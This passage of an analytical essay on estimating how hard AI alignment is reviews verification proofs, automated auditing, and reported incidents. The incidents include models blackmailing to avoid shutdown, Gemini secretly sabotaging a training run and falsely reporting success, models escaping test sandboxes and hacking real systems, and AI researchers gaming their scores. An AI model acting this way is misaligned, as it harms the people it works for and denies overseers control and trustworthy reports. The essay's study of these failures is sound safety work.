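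The same results illustrate that a problem's difficulty is separate from its stakes. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, although he is sure that some of the ideas will eventually be useful. If a million lives had depended on the Riemann hypothesis, more people would have worked on it, but the proof would have needed the same steps.

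### When AI does the work

A scale in person-years is hard to interpret once AI does much of the work. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's estimate that finding its results on ten open problems took about $2,000 of computing at the company's prices for an existing model. In the October release, each result took very roughly $100 to $1,000. The model made about 11 attempts for every result, so if failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each result cost between $1,100 and $11,000. A mathematician paid $200,000 a year would earn that in two days to three weeks.

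AI doesn't reduce the effort of all work by the same factor, so it can also change the order of the landmarks. Herbst (2026) reports in *167 Years, Then a Week* that in November Anthropic released a proof that solved a problem computer scientists had long treated as a warm-up for P versus NP. If AI solves P versus NP before anyone can align a superintelligence, alignment will have been the harder problem for AI, even if P versus NP was harder for people.

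Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check the answer. Of the October results, 42% came with a complete proof that a program had verified. No comparable check can confirm that a superintelligence is aligned. Dearnaley thinks that AI might contribute the equivalent of millions of person-years of work within a few years, which would be enough for a problem the size of Apollo. But he wants trusted people to keep doing the planning, supervision and checking, because a misaligned AI could sabotage the research meant to align it. Some models have done this in experiments.

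The share of the work that only people can do limits how much AI can speed up alignment. Suppose alignment needs another 90,000 person-years, because the 10,000 done so far are 10% of the total. If people have to do a fifth of the remaining work themselves, that leaves them 18,000 person-years however fast the AI is, and a workforce of fixed size can finish at most five times sooner. If people have to do only 1%, that leaves them 900. An estimate of alignment's difficulty for the coming years therefore needs this share as well as the total. The history of steam engines and rockets provides no evidence about that share, since people did all of that work themselves.

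## What proofs and tests of models show

Several recent papers claim to prove that no program can check, for every AI in every situation, whether the AI is aligned. Such a proof does not depend on how much is at stake, because a theorem about neural networks is true whatever people use the networks for.

### What the proofs rule out

In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) argues that no procedure for checking alignment can meet all three of the following conditions if the AI has to behave well on an unlimited range of inputs. The procedure must never approve a misaligned system, never reject an aligned one, and always finish in a reasonable time.

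One obstacle to proving how a network behaves is computing time. In a network of ReLU units, each unit is either on or off for a given input. For any one pattern of on and off units, the output is a linear function of the input, which a computer can check quickly. But 300 units allow up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Good methods skip most of them, but in 2017 Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete. A method that was fast in every case would also provide fast methods for thousands of other problems for which decades of research have found none, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

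For some systems the problem is undecidable: no procedure can always give the right answer, however long it runs. This follows from Rice's theorem of 1953, which covers any question about what a program does, unless the answer is the same for all programs. The theorem applies to systems that can carry out any computation given enough memory. Agarwal acknowledges that it doesn't strictly apply to the language models companies deploy today, because their memory is limited; for those models, the obstacle is how long a procedure would take.

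The other obstacle is that testing gives incomplete evidence, since a tester can try only a limited number of inputs. Agarwal's example is a system that reads a number between 0 and 1 and answers "yes" if the number is above a hidden threshold. The system counts as aligned if its threshold is no higher than 0.05. An aligned system with a threshold of 0.04 and a misaligned one with a threshold of 0.06 give different answers only between 0.04 and 0.06, so a tester who tries 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 can't tell them apart.

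A checker can still be fast and never wrongly approve a system if it sometimes gives no verdict. Agarwal trained a tiny network to keep its output above a limit across a square region of inputs. A checker of this kind could certify that the network did so across 49% of the region, but not across 64%. The network was right at only 95% of the points on a test grid, so some of the shortfall may be due to the network's mistakes.

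### Why the hardest cases may not matter

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, reviews these results and notes that they describe the worst case. They show that some systems are hard to check, but not that the systems people want to build are among them.

The two systems in Agarwal's example are easy to tell apart once the tester knows where the boundary is. Trying the single number 0.05 is enough, because it is above one system's threshold and below the other's. The proof rules this out by placing the boundary only after the tester has chosen which numbers to try. In real testing, the boundary is fixed before the tester chooses, although with a large network the tester may have no idea where to look.

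Rice's theorem also implies that no procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it plays good chess. People have still written excellent chess programs, because they could choose which program to write. Similarly, a programmer who understands how a sorting program works can prove that it sorts lists of any length correctly. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) proposes building AI this way, from small parts that provably have the desired property, combined only in ways that preserve it. Its worked example guarantees that a network will always finish its calculation, which is far from guaranteeing that it will be honest. The paper adds that the main practical difficulty would be defining good behaviour.

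AI companies train their models instead of assembling them from proven parts, so the theorems matter to anyone who wants a guarantee about the trained model. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) counts a system as misaligned if it commits a single violation on any input, a standard so strict that no aircraft would count as safe under it. The theorems are also about checking systems, not building them, so training might produce well-aligned systems that nobody could certify.

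Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, goes much further and calls perfect safety through machine learning "logically impossible". One proof takes a logical formula with m yes-or-no inputs and constructs an AI that is safe only if the formula is true for every combination of inputs. One combination that makes the formula false shows that the AI is unsafe, but showing that it is safe may require checking all 2ᵐ combinations. Yao says this remains true when people tolerate a few failures, and that the tolerance needed in high-stakes uses, such as one failure in a billion, is well within the range where checking is infeasible.

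The proof covers only tolerances smaller than the lowest possible failure rate above zero. For a system with m binary inputs, that rate is one bad combination in 2ᵐ. With 100 inputs it is about 1 in 10³⁰, and it shrinks further as systems become more complex. Someone who can accept one failure in a billion can test random inputs instead. By the rule of three, about 3 billion tests without a failure are enough, however complicated the network is. An AI making 1,000 decisions a second, the rate in one of Yao's examples, would finish them in 35 days. The tests would still have to resemble real use and do no harm, which may be very hard to arrange, but that difficulty doesn't come from the theorem.

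Yao also argues that training will almost never find a safe system, because safe systems take up zero volume in the space of possible systems. But training is a directed search, which can reach a target with no volume, just as a ball rolling downhill can reach the lowest point of a valley. Even random selection found low-hazard systems in Yao's simulation, where 0.372% of the 50,000 simple systems sampled, or about one in 270, had a hazard probability below 1%.

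The stakes are part of Yao's argument, although not of the proof about formulas. Yao reasons that more capable AI can do more damage, so the failure rate society tolerates will approach zero. If less were at stake, the theorem would still be true, but hardly anyone would need the guarantee it rules out. Yao's better reason for studying the worst case is that a capable AI with the wrong aims may search for the rare situations in which its safeguards fail. That would be true however much was at stake, but it assumes that alignment has already gone wrong.

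### Would an aligned AI be a safe one?

Großmann accepts that people can solve narrow alignment problems under restricted conditions. He separately argues that solving alignment would not remove the danger, because AI systems that each do what people intend can still cause harm together or through their effects on society.

One of Großmann's examples comes from a study of predictive policing by Ensign and colleagues. Software sends more police to an area, the police record more crime there, and the software then sends even more police. In another example, a small group of hackers encounters a computer system it doesn't understand. An AI explains the design, interprets some logs and adapts some code. Each answer may be acceptable by itself, but together they make the attack possible. Großmann also cites an experiment by Shen and colleagues in which teams of AI agents met business goals better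 than single agents but did worse on ethics. He concedes that none of the studies of groups showed that the individual agents were perfectly aligned beforehand. Some of the problems may therefore be ordinary misalignment that is easier to see in a group.

If Großmann is right, an easy alignment problem would not make the world safe. Byrnes made the same point to Belrose and Pope. But Großmann's examples are evidence about risk, and they would make alignment harder only if "alignment" meant good results for society as a whole. Großmann himself points out a problem with that definition. Suppose an AI in 2000 had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and had done exactly what everyone wanted at the time. If transformers later caused a disaster, the AI would count as misaligned under that definition.

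### Testing AI with AI

Unlike the proofs, tests can show how real models behave. Early in 2025, Jan Leike was nervous enough about the latest models to write a memo to colleagues at Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated on tests of its code, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and most models of that period would blackmail people in test scenarios to avoid being shut down. In January 2026, Leike admitted in *Alignment is not solved* that the memo "didn't age well".

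The main evidence was automated auditing. One AI model, the auditor, receives a scenario, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web or a model that faces shutdown unless it harms someone. The auditor then tries to get the model under test to misbehave, and a third model judges the transcript. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) was much better aligned than the Claude models released that May, and Opus 4.5 (November) was better still. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was about as good as Opus 4.5.

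The clearest success was with agentic misalignment, in which a model acting as an agent harms the people it works for, such as by blackmailing them. Anthropic added some training examples and prompts aimed at the problem, and the rate of this behavior fell to "essentially 0" with Sonnet 4.5 and stayed there. A failure that had looked ominous had a fairly simple fix. This is good evidence about difficulty, regardless of how serious blackmail by an AI would be.

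Leike calls the method very imperfect. A score near zero covers only the situations the auditor thought of. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that when a model passes 99.9% of a test, the 0.1% it failed is more informative, because a claim of safety has to rule those cases out. Within weeks of Leike's essay, Anthropic found new failures in Opus 4.5, the best-scoring Claude model in his comparison, and in its successor. According to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*, newly developed tests showed both models knowingly giving small amounts of help with chemical weapons while operating a computer.

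In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (July 2026), Lynch, Hughes and colleagues used an AI auditor to look for other kinds of failure. In one simulation, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was working on an experiment that would remove part of another model's ability to report on itself. Gemini objected, but the project's leader overruled it. Gemini then secretly replaced a data file with zeros, so that the training ran normally but changed nothing, and reported success. It confessed only when the leader asked detailed questions.

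Gemini interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. One other model hid its interference once, and the remaining ten never did. Several of those ten often blocked or altered the work but told the team, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in 13 of 20 runs. Twenty runs without a failure are weak evidence, since a model that hid its interference 13% of the time would still have about a 6% chance of passing all of them. Lynch and colleagues also warn that they developed the scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.5, so other models may have done well only because nobody found a version they would fail.

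These results are compatible with Leike's. Developers can evidently fix the failures they know about, but a determined search can still find more. Scores on old tests don't show how many failures are left. A better sign of progress would be if auditors needed more and more effort to find each new failure.

Models may also behave better when they suspect they are being tested. Anthropic found that one set of training data had made Opus 4.5 more likely to suspect this. After Anthropic removed the data, the model was less suspicious and behaved better, so Leike thinks this suspicion explains only a small part of the improvement. In the sabotage scenario, Gemini wrote in 12 of the 20 runs that it might be in a test, and it secretly interfered in 7 of those 12, compared with 4 of the other 8. Neither result covers a model that suspects a test without writing it down.

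### Has anyone met the hard part yet?

Evan Hubinger agrees that current models are well aligned, but in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025) he argues that developers have faced only the easy version of the problem. When a model misbehaves today, people can read what it did, see that it was wrong and train it again. He would expect this to work whether the rest of the problem is as hard as building the steam engine or as hard as the Apollo program, so he thinks its success does little to rule out the harder case.

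In early 2024 Hubinger had listed three ways in which a model might acquire bad aims, and estimated the chance that each would be a catastrophic problem:

| Possible source of bad aims | Chance of catastrophe, early 2024 | Evidence by late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text | 5–10% | Little sign of it, so he lowered the chance to 1–5% |
| Later training that happens to favour a misaligned character | 10–15% | Cases that were easy to spot |
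| Long training on real-world goals, such as running a company | 20–25% | Hardly any, because developers had done little such training |

If we take the middle of each range and treat the three as independent, the chance of at least one catastrophic problem was about 37% in 2024. Lowering only the first figure reduces it to 34%, a small change because the good news concerned the source he worried about least.

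Hubinger expects the second problem to get worse as models improve. A language model can imitate many characters, and the characters that resorted to blackmail resembled villains in stories about AI. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic traces the blackmail to internet text about evil AI. A more capable model could imitate a villain that is better at hiding its intentions.

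The third problem worries him most. Training an AI to run a business for years rewards it for gathering money and influence and for staying in operation. If enough of this training gave the AI long-term goals of its own, it would have a reason to act aligned so that nobody changed them. Further training would then have only good behaviour to reinforce and would leave the goals unchanged.

One critic replied that the pessimists' earlier predictions had failed. Some had expected AI to surpass human intelligence in minutes, but the critic thinks it will take 5 to 20 years. They had also expected capable AI to pursue its goals ruthlessly, but today's models behave more like people. The critic expects developers to keep learning from their mistakes and to use each aligned model to help align a slightly smarter one.

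Failed predictions are a good reason to trust the theory behind them less, but a weaker reason to dismiss Hubinger's forecast, which concerns a kind of training that had hardly begun. He and his co-authors also argued in 2023 that text prediction alone would probably not produce a misaligned agent, and so far they have been right. He accepts that no single new model is likely to be able to take over the world, but he fears that a misaligned model will help design its successor and pass on its own aims.

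They also disagree about whether each new model will be only slightly smarter than the last. Hubinger thinks the gaps are growing, partly because the length of the tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling. If that length goes from one hour to two and then to four, the gaps grow when measured in hours but stay the same when measured in doublings. Nobody knows which unit better matches how hard it is to supervise the next model.

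### AI that does alignment research

Leike agrees that aligning a superintelligence is an unsolved problem and might be extremely difficult. But he thinks people have a much easier job, which is to build an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and trustworthy enough to do the rest.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested part of this plan on ten failures that researchers can already measure, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. For each failure, five AI researchers running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours inventing training methods and trying them on a small model. A method's score was the geometric mean of its results on three to five tests, which is lower than the ordinary average when results are uneven. For example, a method that closed 90% of the gap to a perfect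 score on two tests and 10% on a third would score 43%, while the ordinary average would be 63%.

For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a test that the AI researchers had never seen. The methods chosen for further trials still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety also each spent up to eight hours devising a method. The best AI method beat the best human method on all seven failures that these people covered. For deception, Anthropic reports that the AI researchers closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the human participants.

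The comparison favours the AI researchers, because they could revise their methods after seeing the results and the people couldn't. The AI's figure was also the best of about 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. But the work cost remarkably little. At about $4 an hour each, running all five AI researchers for 48 hours costs $960, not counting the computing used for training. For failures that people can measure well, alignment now looks easy by almost any definition.

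Good measurement was essential, though. When the AI researchers worked on only one test, their improvements did not carry over to others. Monitors also caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 research runs. This mostly involved resubmitting a method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance, imitating the test data, or hiding that a rule had been broken.

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) discuss work that nobody can measure well, such as judging whether a test of honesty gives any evidence about a smarter model, or whether fifty experiments together show that the model is safe. Human judgment on such questions is often wrong, and an AI trained to win people's approval will tend to make the mistakes they don't notice. Bowkis and colleagues think this could lead people to trust a misaligned AI even if no AI was trying to deceive them.

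Much of the danger comes from errors that occur together. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 30% chance of being wrong. If the errors were independent, the chance that all ten were wrong would be about 6 in a million. If there is also a 5% chance that all ten rely on the same false assumption, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 5%. Copies of one AI model are especially likely to share assumptions.

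Bowkis and colleagues add that other sciences recover from shared mistakes, as physicists did after believing for decades that light travels through an invisible "aether". They doubt that alignment researchers would be able to recover, because a mistake could release a misaligned AI before anyone noticed. This doubt depends on the consequences of failure, but the rest of their argument would apply to any subject in which people can't recognize a right answer.

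Leike is more optimistic about these judgments. He expects that people can follow the work of an AI that is only as good as they are, and he suggests having AI repeat the most interesting experiments many times. Repetition would catch lucky results but not a false assumption shared by every repeat. He also reports that Anthropic spent much of 2025 on tasks that are hard to judge and made little progress.

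### Failures outside the simulations

Most of this evidence comes from simulations, but in July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking and had been told they had no internet access.

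Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published at the end of August, blames poor security and two alignment failures. One was motivated reasoning, as the models may have explained away signs that the systems were real. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. Britain's AI Security Institute had meanwhile reported that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions in a test where it was supposed to have internet access.

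OpenAI had disclosed similar misbehavior by its models, which used a previously unknown software flaw to escape from a sealed environment during a test. Großmann quotes an investigation of how OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, but added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue".

Anthropic first found three incidents in about 141,000 test transcripts, or one in 47,000. SecurityWeek reports that this search missed a batch of transcripts later found to contain a fourth incident, from January 2026, the month of Leike's essay. At a rate of one in 47,000, an audit of 20 runs would have only about a 0.04% chance of catching an incident. However, the models may have had few opportunities to break into anything, so the rate could be much higher when they have one.

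Anthropic suspects that part of the cause was training tasks that a model could pass by cheating. To test this, it trained a model on 80 such tasks. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own scoring. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave as much. Earlier in the year, the company had found problems in more than 10% of its training tasks, and its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

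At least part of the problem is quality control, which is at the easy end of the scale. People could see what the models had done wrong, and they have a plausible cause to work on. But a well-funded company that was looking for this kind of cheating still let some through, and it searched for the break-ins only after OpenAI had disclosed its own. The incidents are stronger evidence that people may fail at fairly easy alignment work than that the work is hard.

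### Better models and higher standards

In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026), Boaz Barak argues that models are becoming better aligned as they become more capable, but not fast enough to match the higher stakes. He calls the graphs "fake" because they show his intuitions rather than data.

Auditors can test a claim about how models behave without knowing how much harm a failure would do. A claim about whether that behaviour meets a standard also depends on the stakes, because they help to set the standard. Suppose a new generation of models fails once in 10,000 tasks instead of once in 1,000, but people now trust it with work in which each failure does 100 times as much harm. The models are ten times more reliable, but the expected harm per task has risen tenfold. It would have stayed level only if the failure rate had fallen to one in 100,000.

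Barak's first claim would still be true if the same models did only unimportant work, but his second might not be. A higher standard takes more work to meet, so he isn't confusing importance with difficulty. But he doesn't say what failure rate would be good enough, so a reader can't tell whether alignment is falling short by a factor of two or a thousand.

Barak also has views about the work that don't depend on the stakes. He expects progress to come from many rounds of experiments and from finding ways to turn more computing power into honesty and obedience, rather than from one missing clever idea. That sounds more like the Apollo program than the P versus NP problem. Researchers have concentrated for years on one model in one conversation, but they will also have to align huge numbers of agents working together. Barak disagrees with people who think current models are aligned well enough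 to take over the research, and says that AI will help but "will not be a magic bullet".

His optimism depends on models not having schemed much so far. If they started scheming, he thinks even measuring their alignment would be hard, because they already know a lot about their own situation. The scores that support his first claim could then keep improving while the models became less aligned.

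## How to keep the two questions apart

Barak states his claim about how models behave separately from his claim about what the stakes require, so readers can check the first without settling the second. Anyone who writes, reviews or commissions an estimate of difficulty can make this possible in six steps:

1. Fix the task and the standard of success.
2. State the stakes and the difficulty in separate sentences.
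3. List the evidence for each.
4. If the same evidence is on both lists, name a valid link that lets it count twice, or strike it from the list where it doesn't belong.
5. Change only the stakes and see whether the estimate of difficulty moves.
6. Report both answers before combining them into a risk or a priority.

A person commissioning estimates should do the first step before approaching experts, because otherwise each expert may estimate a different job. A reviewer will usually start by sorting the evidence, and will often find that the writer never stated a standard.

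One reviewer probably isn't enough. In *Better Together*, a 2019 study, 15 people used a checklist based on the standards for US intelligence analysis to rate the reasoning in 64 reports. Individual ratings were unreliable even after training, but averages across raters were much more reliable. *Better Together* recommends at least three raters. Three reviewers of a difficulty estimate could sort the evidence separately and then discuss the items they had put on different lists.

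### Rewriting a paragraph

This invented paragraph mixes the two questions in a common way:

> Aligning an AI that can run a research laboratory will be extraordinarily hard. One failure could kill everyone, so our methods have to work perfectly. More than half of AI researchers call the problem very important. Today's models still cheat on tests of their code, and people can't reliably check the work of a system more capable than they are. We should expect alignment to take decades, and we may have only a few years.

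"Perfectly" is not a usable standard, because no amount of testing can show that a system will never fail. Suppose the writer replaces it with a system that secretly sabotages its work in fewer than one task in a million. The claims then sort as follows:

| Claim | What it is about | What the writer does with it |
|---|---|---|
| One failure could kill everyone | Stakes | Keeps it there, and names any link to difficulty |
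| Most researchers call the problem very important | Stakes | Moves it there or drops it |
| Models cheat on tests | Difficulty | Keeps it |
| People can't reliably check the work | Difficulty | Keeps it |
| Alignment will take decades | Difficulty | Drops it, unless there is evidence for the number |
| We may have only a few years | Timelines | Moves it to a separate forecast |

The possibility of extinction can add to the difficulty of alignment in two ways. First, it is a reason to demand a low failure rate. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is at most one in a million takes about 3 million realistic trials without a failure. Second, developers might have no chance to correct a failure they missed. Once the writer has stated both, the number of deaths adds nothing more to the difficulty.

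The writer then imagines a second human civilization beyond the AI's reach and keeps the same failure rate. Models would still cheat and people would still struggle to check their work, but the writer can no longer say why the job should take decades instead of five years. A revised version might read:

An AI with the wrong aims that ran a research laboratory could build a successor that kills everyone. We don't know how long it would take to build a laboratory AI that secretly sabotages its work in fewer than one task in a million. Present methods are probably not enough, because models still cheat on tests of their code and people can't reliably check work that is beyond them. Showing that a system met this standard would take about 3 million realistic tests without a failure, and we might be unable to undo a failure that the tests missed. Because so much is at stake, nobody should put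 such a system in charge of a laboratory before it meets the standard, however long that takes.

The conclusion no longer includes "extraordinarily hard" or "decades". It keeps the claim that present methods fall short and adds a recommendation that would be just as sensible if the work took only a year. A critic can now argue that cheating is becoming rarer, or that AI can help people check the work, without appearing to dismiss the risk of extinction.

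### Likelihood and severity in risk matrices

Engineers and emergency planners have long given hazards separate scores for likelihood and severity. They often plot the scores on a grid called a risk matrix, where a factory fire might be in the "unlikely" row and the "severe" column. The colour of the cell shows how urgently someone should act.

Scoring likelihood and severity separately doesn't guarantee that people judge them separately. In the studies reported in *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications* (Liefgreen, Jenkins and colleagues, 2024), some weather forecasters chose a higher likelihood row for severe damage, although the matrix already had a column for severity. When forecasters turned warnings on the matrix back into percentages, those in three of the four countries gave higher percentages for severe damage than for minor damage in the same likelihood row,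 for at least some rows. Severity can therefore raise a probability once when a forecaster issues a warning and again when someone reads it. Having different people score the likelihood, without telling them how bad the damage would be, could prevent the first increase.

The grid also loses information. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) calculated that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously rank fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, partly because very different hazards can end up in the same cell. If more likely hazards tend to be less severe, a matrix can do worse than guessing.

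Suppose a firm rates a hazard "medium" if its probability is above 50% or the possible loss is above $50 million, and "low" otherwise. A 60% chance of losing $15 million is then medium, with an expected loss of $9 million. A 40% chance of losing $35 million is low, although its expected loss is $14 million. For both hazards, the probability in percent and the loss in millions of dollars add up to 75. Among all hazards with that total, every "low" one has a larger expected loss than every "medium" one, so the firm would do better to reverse their ratings.

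Better labels can help. In *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) tested 2,699 people in Britain in two experiments. In the first, people who saw an ordinary matrix correctly answered 7.6 of 18 questions about comparing risks on average, barely more than the 7.2 for people who read a short text instead. Each step on the scales stood for a fivefold increase, which labels from 1 to 5 conceal. In the second experiment, relabelling the steps 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 raised the average score from 7.6 to 10.4. Similar labels might improve the five-point ratings of AI research areas.

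A risk matrix scores only the likelihood and severity of a harm, so anyone who adapts one for AI needs a third score for difficulty, meaning how much work a solution would take.

### When severity sets the standard

Some safety engineers deliberately use severity to decide how reliable a system must be. The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) covers systems such as one that closes a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. Engineers following the standard first decide what risk is tolerable, considering how badly an accident could injure people and how many it could affect. They then work out how much the safety system has to reduce the existing risk.

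The result is a safety integrity level from 1 to 4. According to the University of Edinburgh's lecture on the standard, *ISO 61508 Development* (2024), a level 1 system that acts only in rare emergencies is allowed to fail in one in 10 to one in 100 of them. Each higher level is ten times stricter, so level 4 allows one failure in 10,000 to one in 100,000.

Suppose the pressure in a tank gets dangerously high once every 10 years, and people will tolerate one explosion in 50,000 years. The valve system can then fail in at most one emergency in 5,000, which is level 3. If an explosion would kill ten times as many people, the system can fail in at most one emergency in 50,000 to keep expected deaths the same, which is level 4. If it would kill a hundred times as many, the limit is one in 500,000.

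The standard doesn't allow a target that strict for a single system. It stops at one failure in 100,000, which IEC considers the best engineers can currently achieve with fairly complex systems. The owner would have to add another safeguard or redesign the plant. In this example, the stakes affect the explicit requirement for the failure rate but not what engineers can build.

A safety integrity level is a requirement, but people sometimes mistake it for proof that a system is safe. Redmill complains in *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels* that developers often misunderstand the levels and apply them inconsistently. The standard recommends methods of writing software for each level, but Bishop (2005) argues in *SILs and Software* that there is no technical basis for assuming that those methods achieve the failure rate required at that level.

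Bishop's example is a program of 200,000 lines that engineers had written with level 1 methods. He estimated that one or two dangerous faults remained when its final tests began. If a program starts a test of T hours with N faults, and engineers fix each fault the first time it causes a failure, then the failure rate afterwards is at most

N / (eT)

where e is about 2.718. The test lasted 1,060 hours, so the formula guarantees an average of only 1,440 to 2,880 hours between dangerous failures. Level 1 requires at least 100,000. The program then ran for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure, so it may have been better than the formula suggests, but nobody had shown that it came close to level 1. It was still acceptable in use because other safeguards limited the harm.

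An AI company could also wrongly assume that a system is safe because the company followed the procedure meant for its most dangerous systems. Following that procedure shows how seriously the company takes the stakes, but it has to test the system to find out whether the system meets the standard.

### Separate sentences in intelligence reports

US intelligence analysts have to separate a different pair of judgments: how likely an event is, and how confident they are in the basis for that judgment. Under *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. They should also distinguish their information from their assumptions, explain what follows if an important assumption is wrong, and name signs that would change their judgment.

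The rule followed years of confusion. In 2002, US agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, in a report that gave confidence levels without explaining them. Senior officials later complained that they couldn't tell what such levels meant. The National Intelligence University (NIU, 2024) found that the confusion continued after 2015, partly because the same factors affect judgments of both likelihood and confidence. It gives an example of a nonsensical forecast: "Sylvania almost certainly will invade Freedonia tomorrow. We have low confidence in this judgment". The forecast follows the rule by using separate sentences, but weak evidence can't justify near-certainty.

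Stakes and difficulty are easier to separate than likelihood and confidence, since a problem can be easy to solve and still important. But the failure of the intelligence rule suggests that rearranging sentences is not enough. If the thought of extinction is the only support for both claims, putting them in separate sentences doesn't help, so the procedure also requires a list of evidence for each.

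ODNI also assigns a range of probabilities to each approved term, such as 55–80% for "likely". *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, a 2021 paper, re-analyses an experiment in which the scale did not give readers enough shared understanding for such important messages. An estimate of how hard AI alignment will be should therefore give its numbers directly, such as "500 to 5,000 person-years", instead of relying on "hard" or "very hard".

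Writers can also be more specific about confidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, divide it into how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable people disagree, and how much new information could change the estimate. In one of their experiments, even people with no experience of such assessments could consistently tell the three apart. The third is especially useful for alignment, because people should respond differently to an estimate that one experiment could overturn next month than to one that will stay uncertain for years.

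### Asking for difficulty estimates without the stakes

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI already has separate questions about the importance and difficulty of alignment. It could also give respondents a task and a failure rate, and ask them to estimate a range of person-years.

A research group could also ask engineers for estimates without telling them what the system is for. This is difficult with a whole AI, because anyone who reads that it will outperform the best scientists can guess what is at stake. It is easier with parts of the problem that can be described without mentioning extinction. For instance, engineers could estimate the work needed to build a monitor that catches 99% of the cases in which a coding agent tampers with its own tests, while raising a false alarm in at most one in 1,000 honest cases.

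A second group could estimate the same job after reading about the possible catastrophe, as in the comparison between a power grid and crossword puzzles. If its estimates were higher, the researchers should check whether it had assumed a stricter failure rate or added tests nobody asked for. The estimates also wouldn't add up to the difficulty of alignment, because the hardest part may be making sure the monitor still works on a much more capable model.

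### Indicators agreed in advance

Other evidence about difficulty will come from experiments, and people can agree beforehand on what the results would mean. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers what should happen if the US government takes over AGI development and runs it as one project. One of her priorities is for the project to continually assess how hard alignment is and whether the work is on track to solve it before AI surpasses people.

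She suggests three indicators: reward hacking, deception, and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. If these are hard to reduce, alignment may be harder than people hoped. If methods for reducing them keep working as models grow, it may be easier. The project would choose its measurements in advance and reassess its chances as models improve. If it found itself falling behind, it might be able to stop in time.

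All three indicators would give the same readings if less were at stake. But she leaves it to the project to decide what counts as stubborn, and a low score for deception could mean that a model has become more honest or just better at hiding its deception. Anthropic's success against blackmail also showed that developers can nearly eliminate a known failure while others remain. It would be more informative to test whether a fix works on larger models and on failures its inventors never saw. Martin's ten levels offer further predictions to test.

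Agreeing on such a test helps even when people start far apart. Suppose an optimist gives an 80% chance that alignment is easy and a pessimist gives 20%. They agree that a fix for reward hacking has an 80% chance of working on a model ten times larger if alignment is easy, and a 30% chance if it is hard. By Bayes' theorem, their views should then change as follows:

| | Before the test | If the fix works | If the fix fails |
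|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist's chance that alignment is easy | 80% | 91% | 53% |
| Pessimist's chance that alignment is easy | 20% | 40% | 7% |

They would still disagree, but neither could dismiss an unwelcome result afterwards by saying that it had never mattered.

Finding a test that both sides accept is itself a research problem. Holden Karnofsky's *Detailed discussion of important, actionable questions for the most important century*, an appendix from 2022, asks which experimental results would most change people's estimates of how hard alignment will be. It bothered him that he couldn't easily describe even an imaginary result that would substantially change his own estimate. He knew of fewer than ten people who were highly focused on the question or likely to produce noticeable insights about it within a year or so.

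Karnofsky suggests starting with a naive experiment and improving it. In his example, researchers train a model to give answers that hurried raters consider helpful, honest and harmless. Other raters then examine the answers with more time and care. If they approve too, that is some evidence that the model learned to behave well and not just to fool the first group. The next step is to list the experiment's flaws, such as the possibility that the model can fool careful raters too, and design a better one. He would count it as progress if optimists and pessimists agreed on what even a wildly unrealistic experiment would show. If nobody can run the experiment yet, forecasters can predict its result.

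He also proposes sharper versions of the question "How difficult is alignment?", and two of them show why the wording matters. One is how long developers would have to delay advanced AI to bring the chance of a catastrophe below a chosen level. This is close to a measure of difficulty, because it measures what is needed to meet a set standard. The other is what share of the value of an excellent future people should expect to lose because of misaligned AI. This is a measure of risk, and the answer would fall if governments became better at stopping reckless companies, even if alignment stayed just as hard.

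### Who should make the estimate

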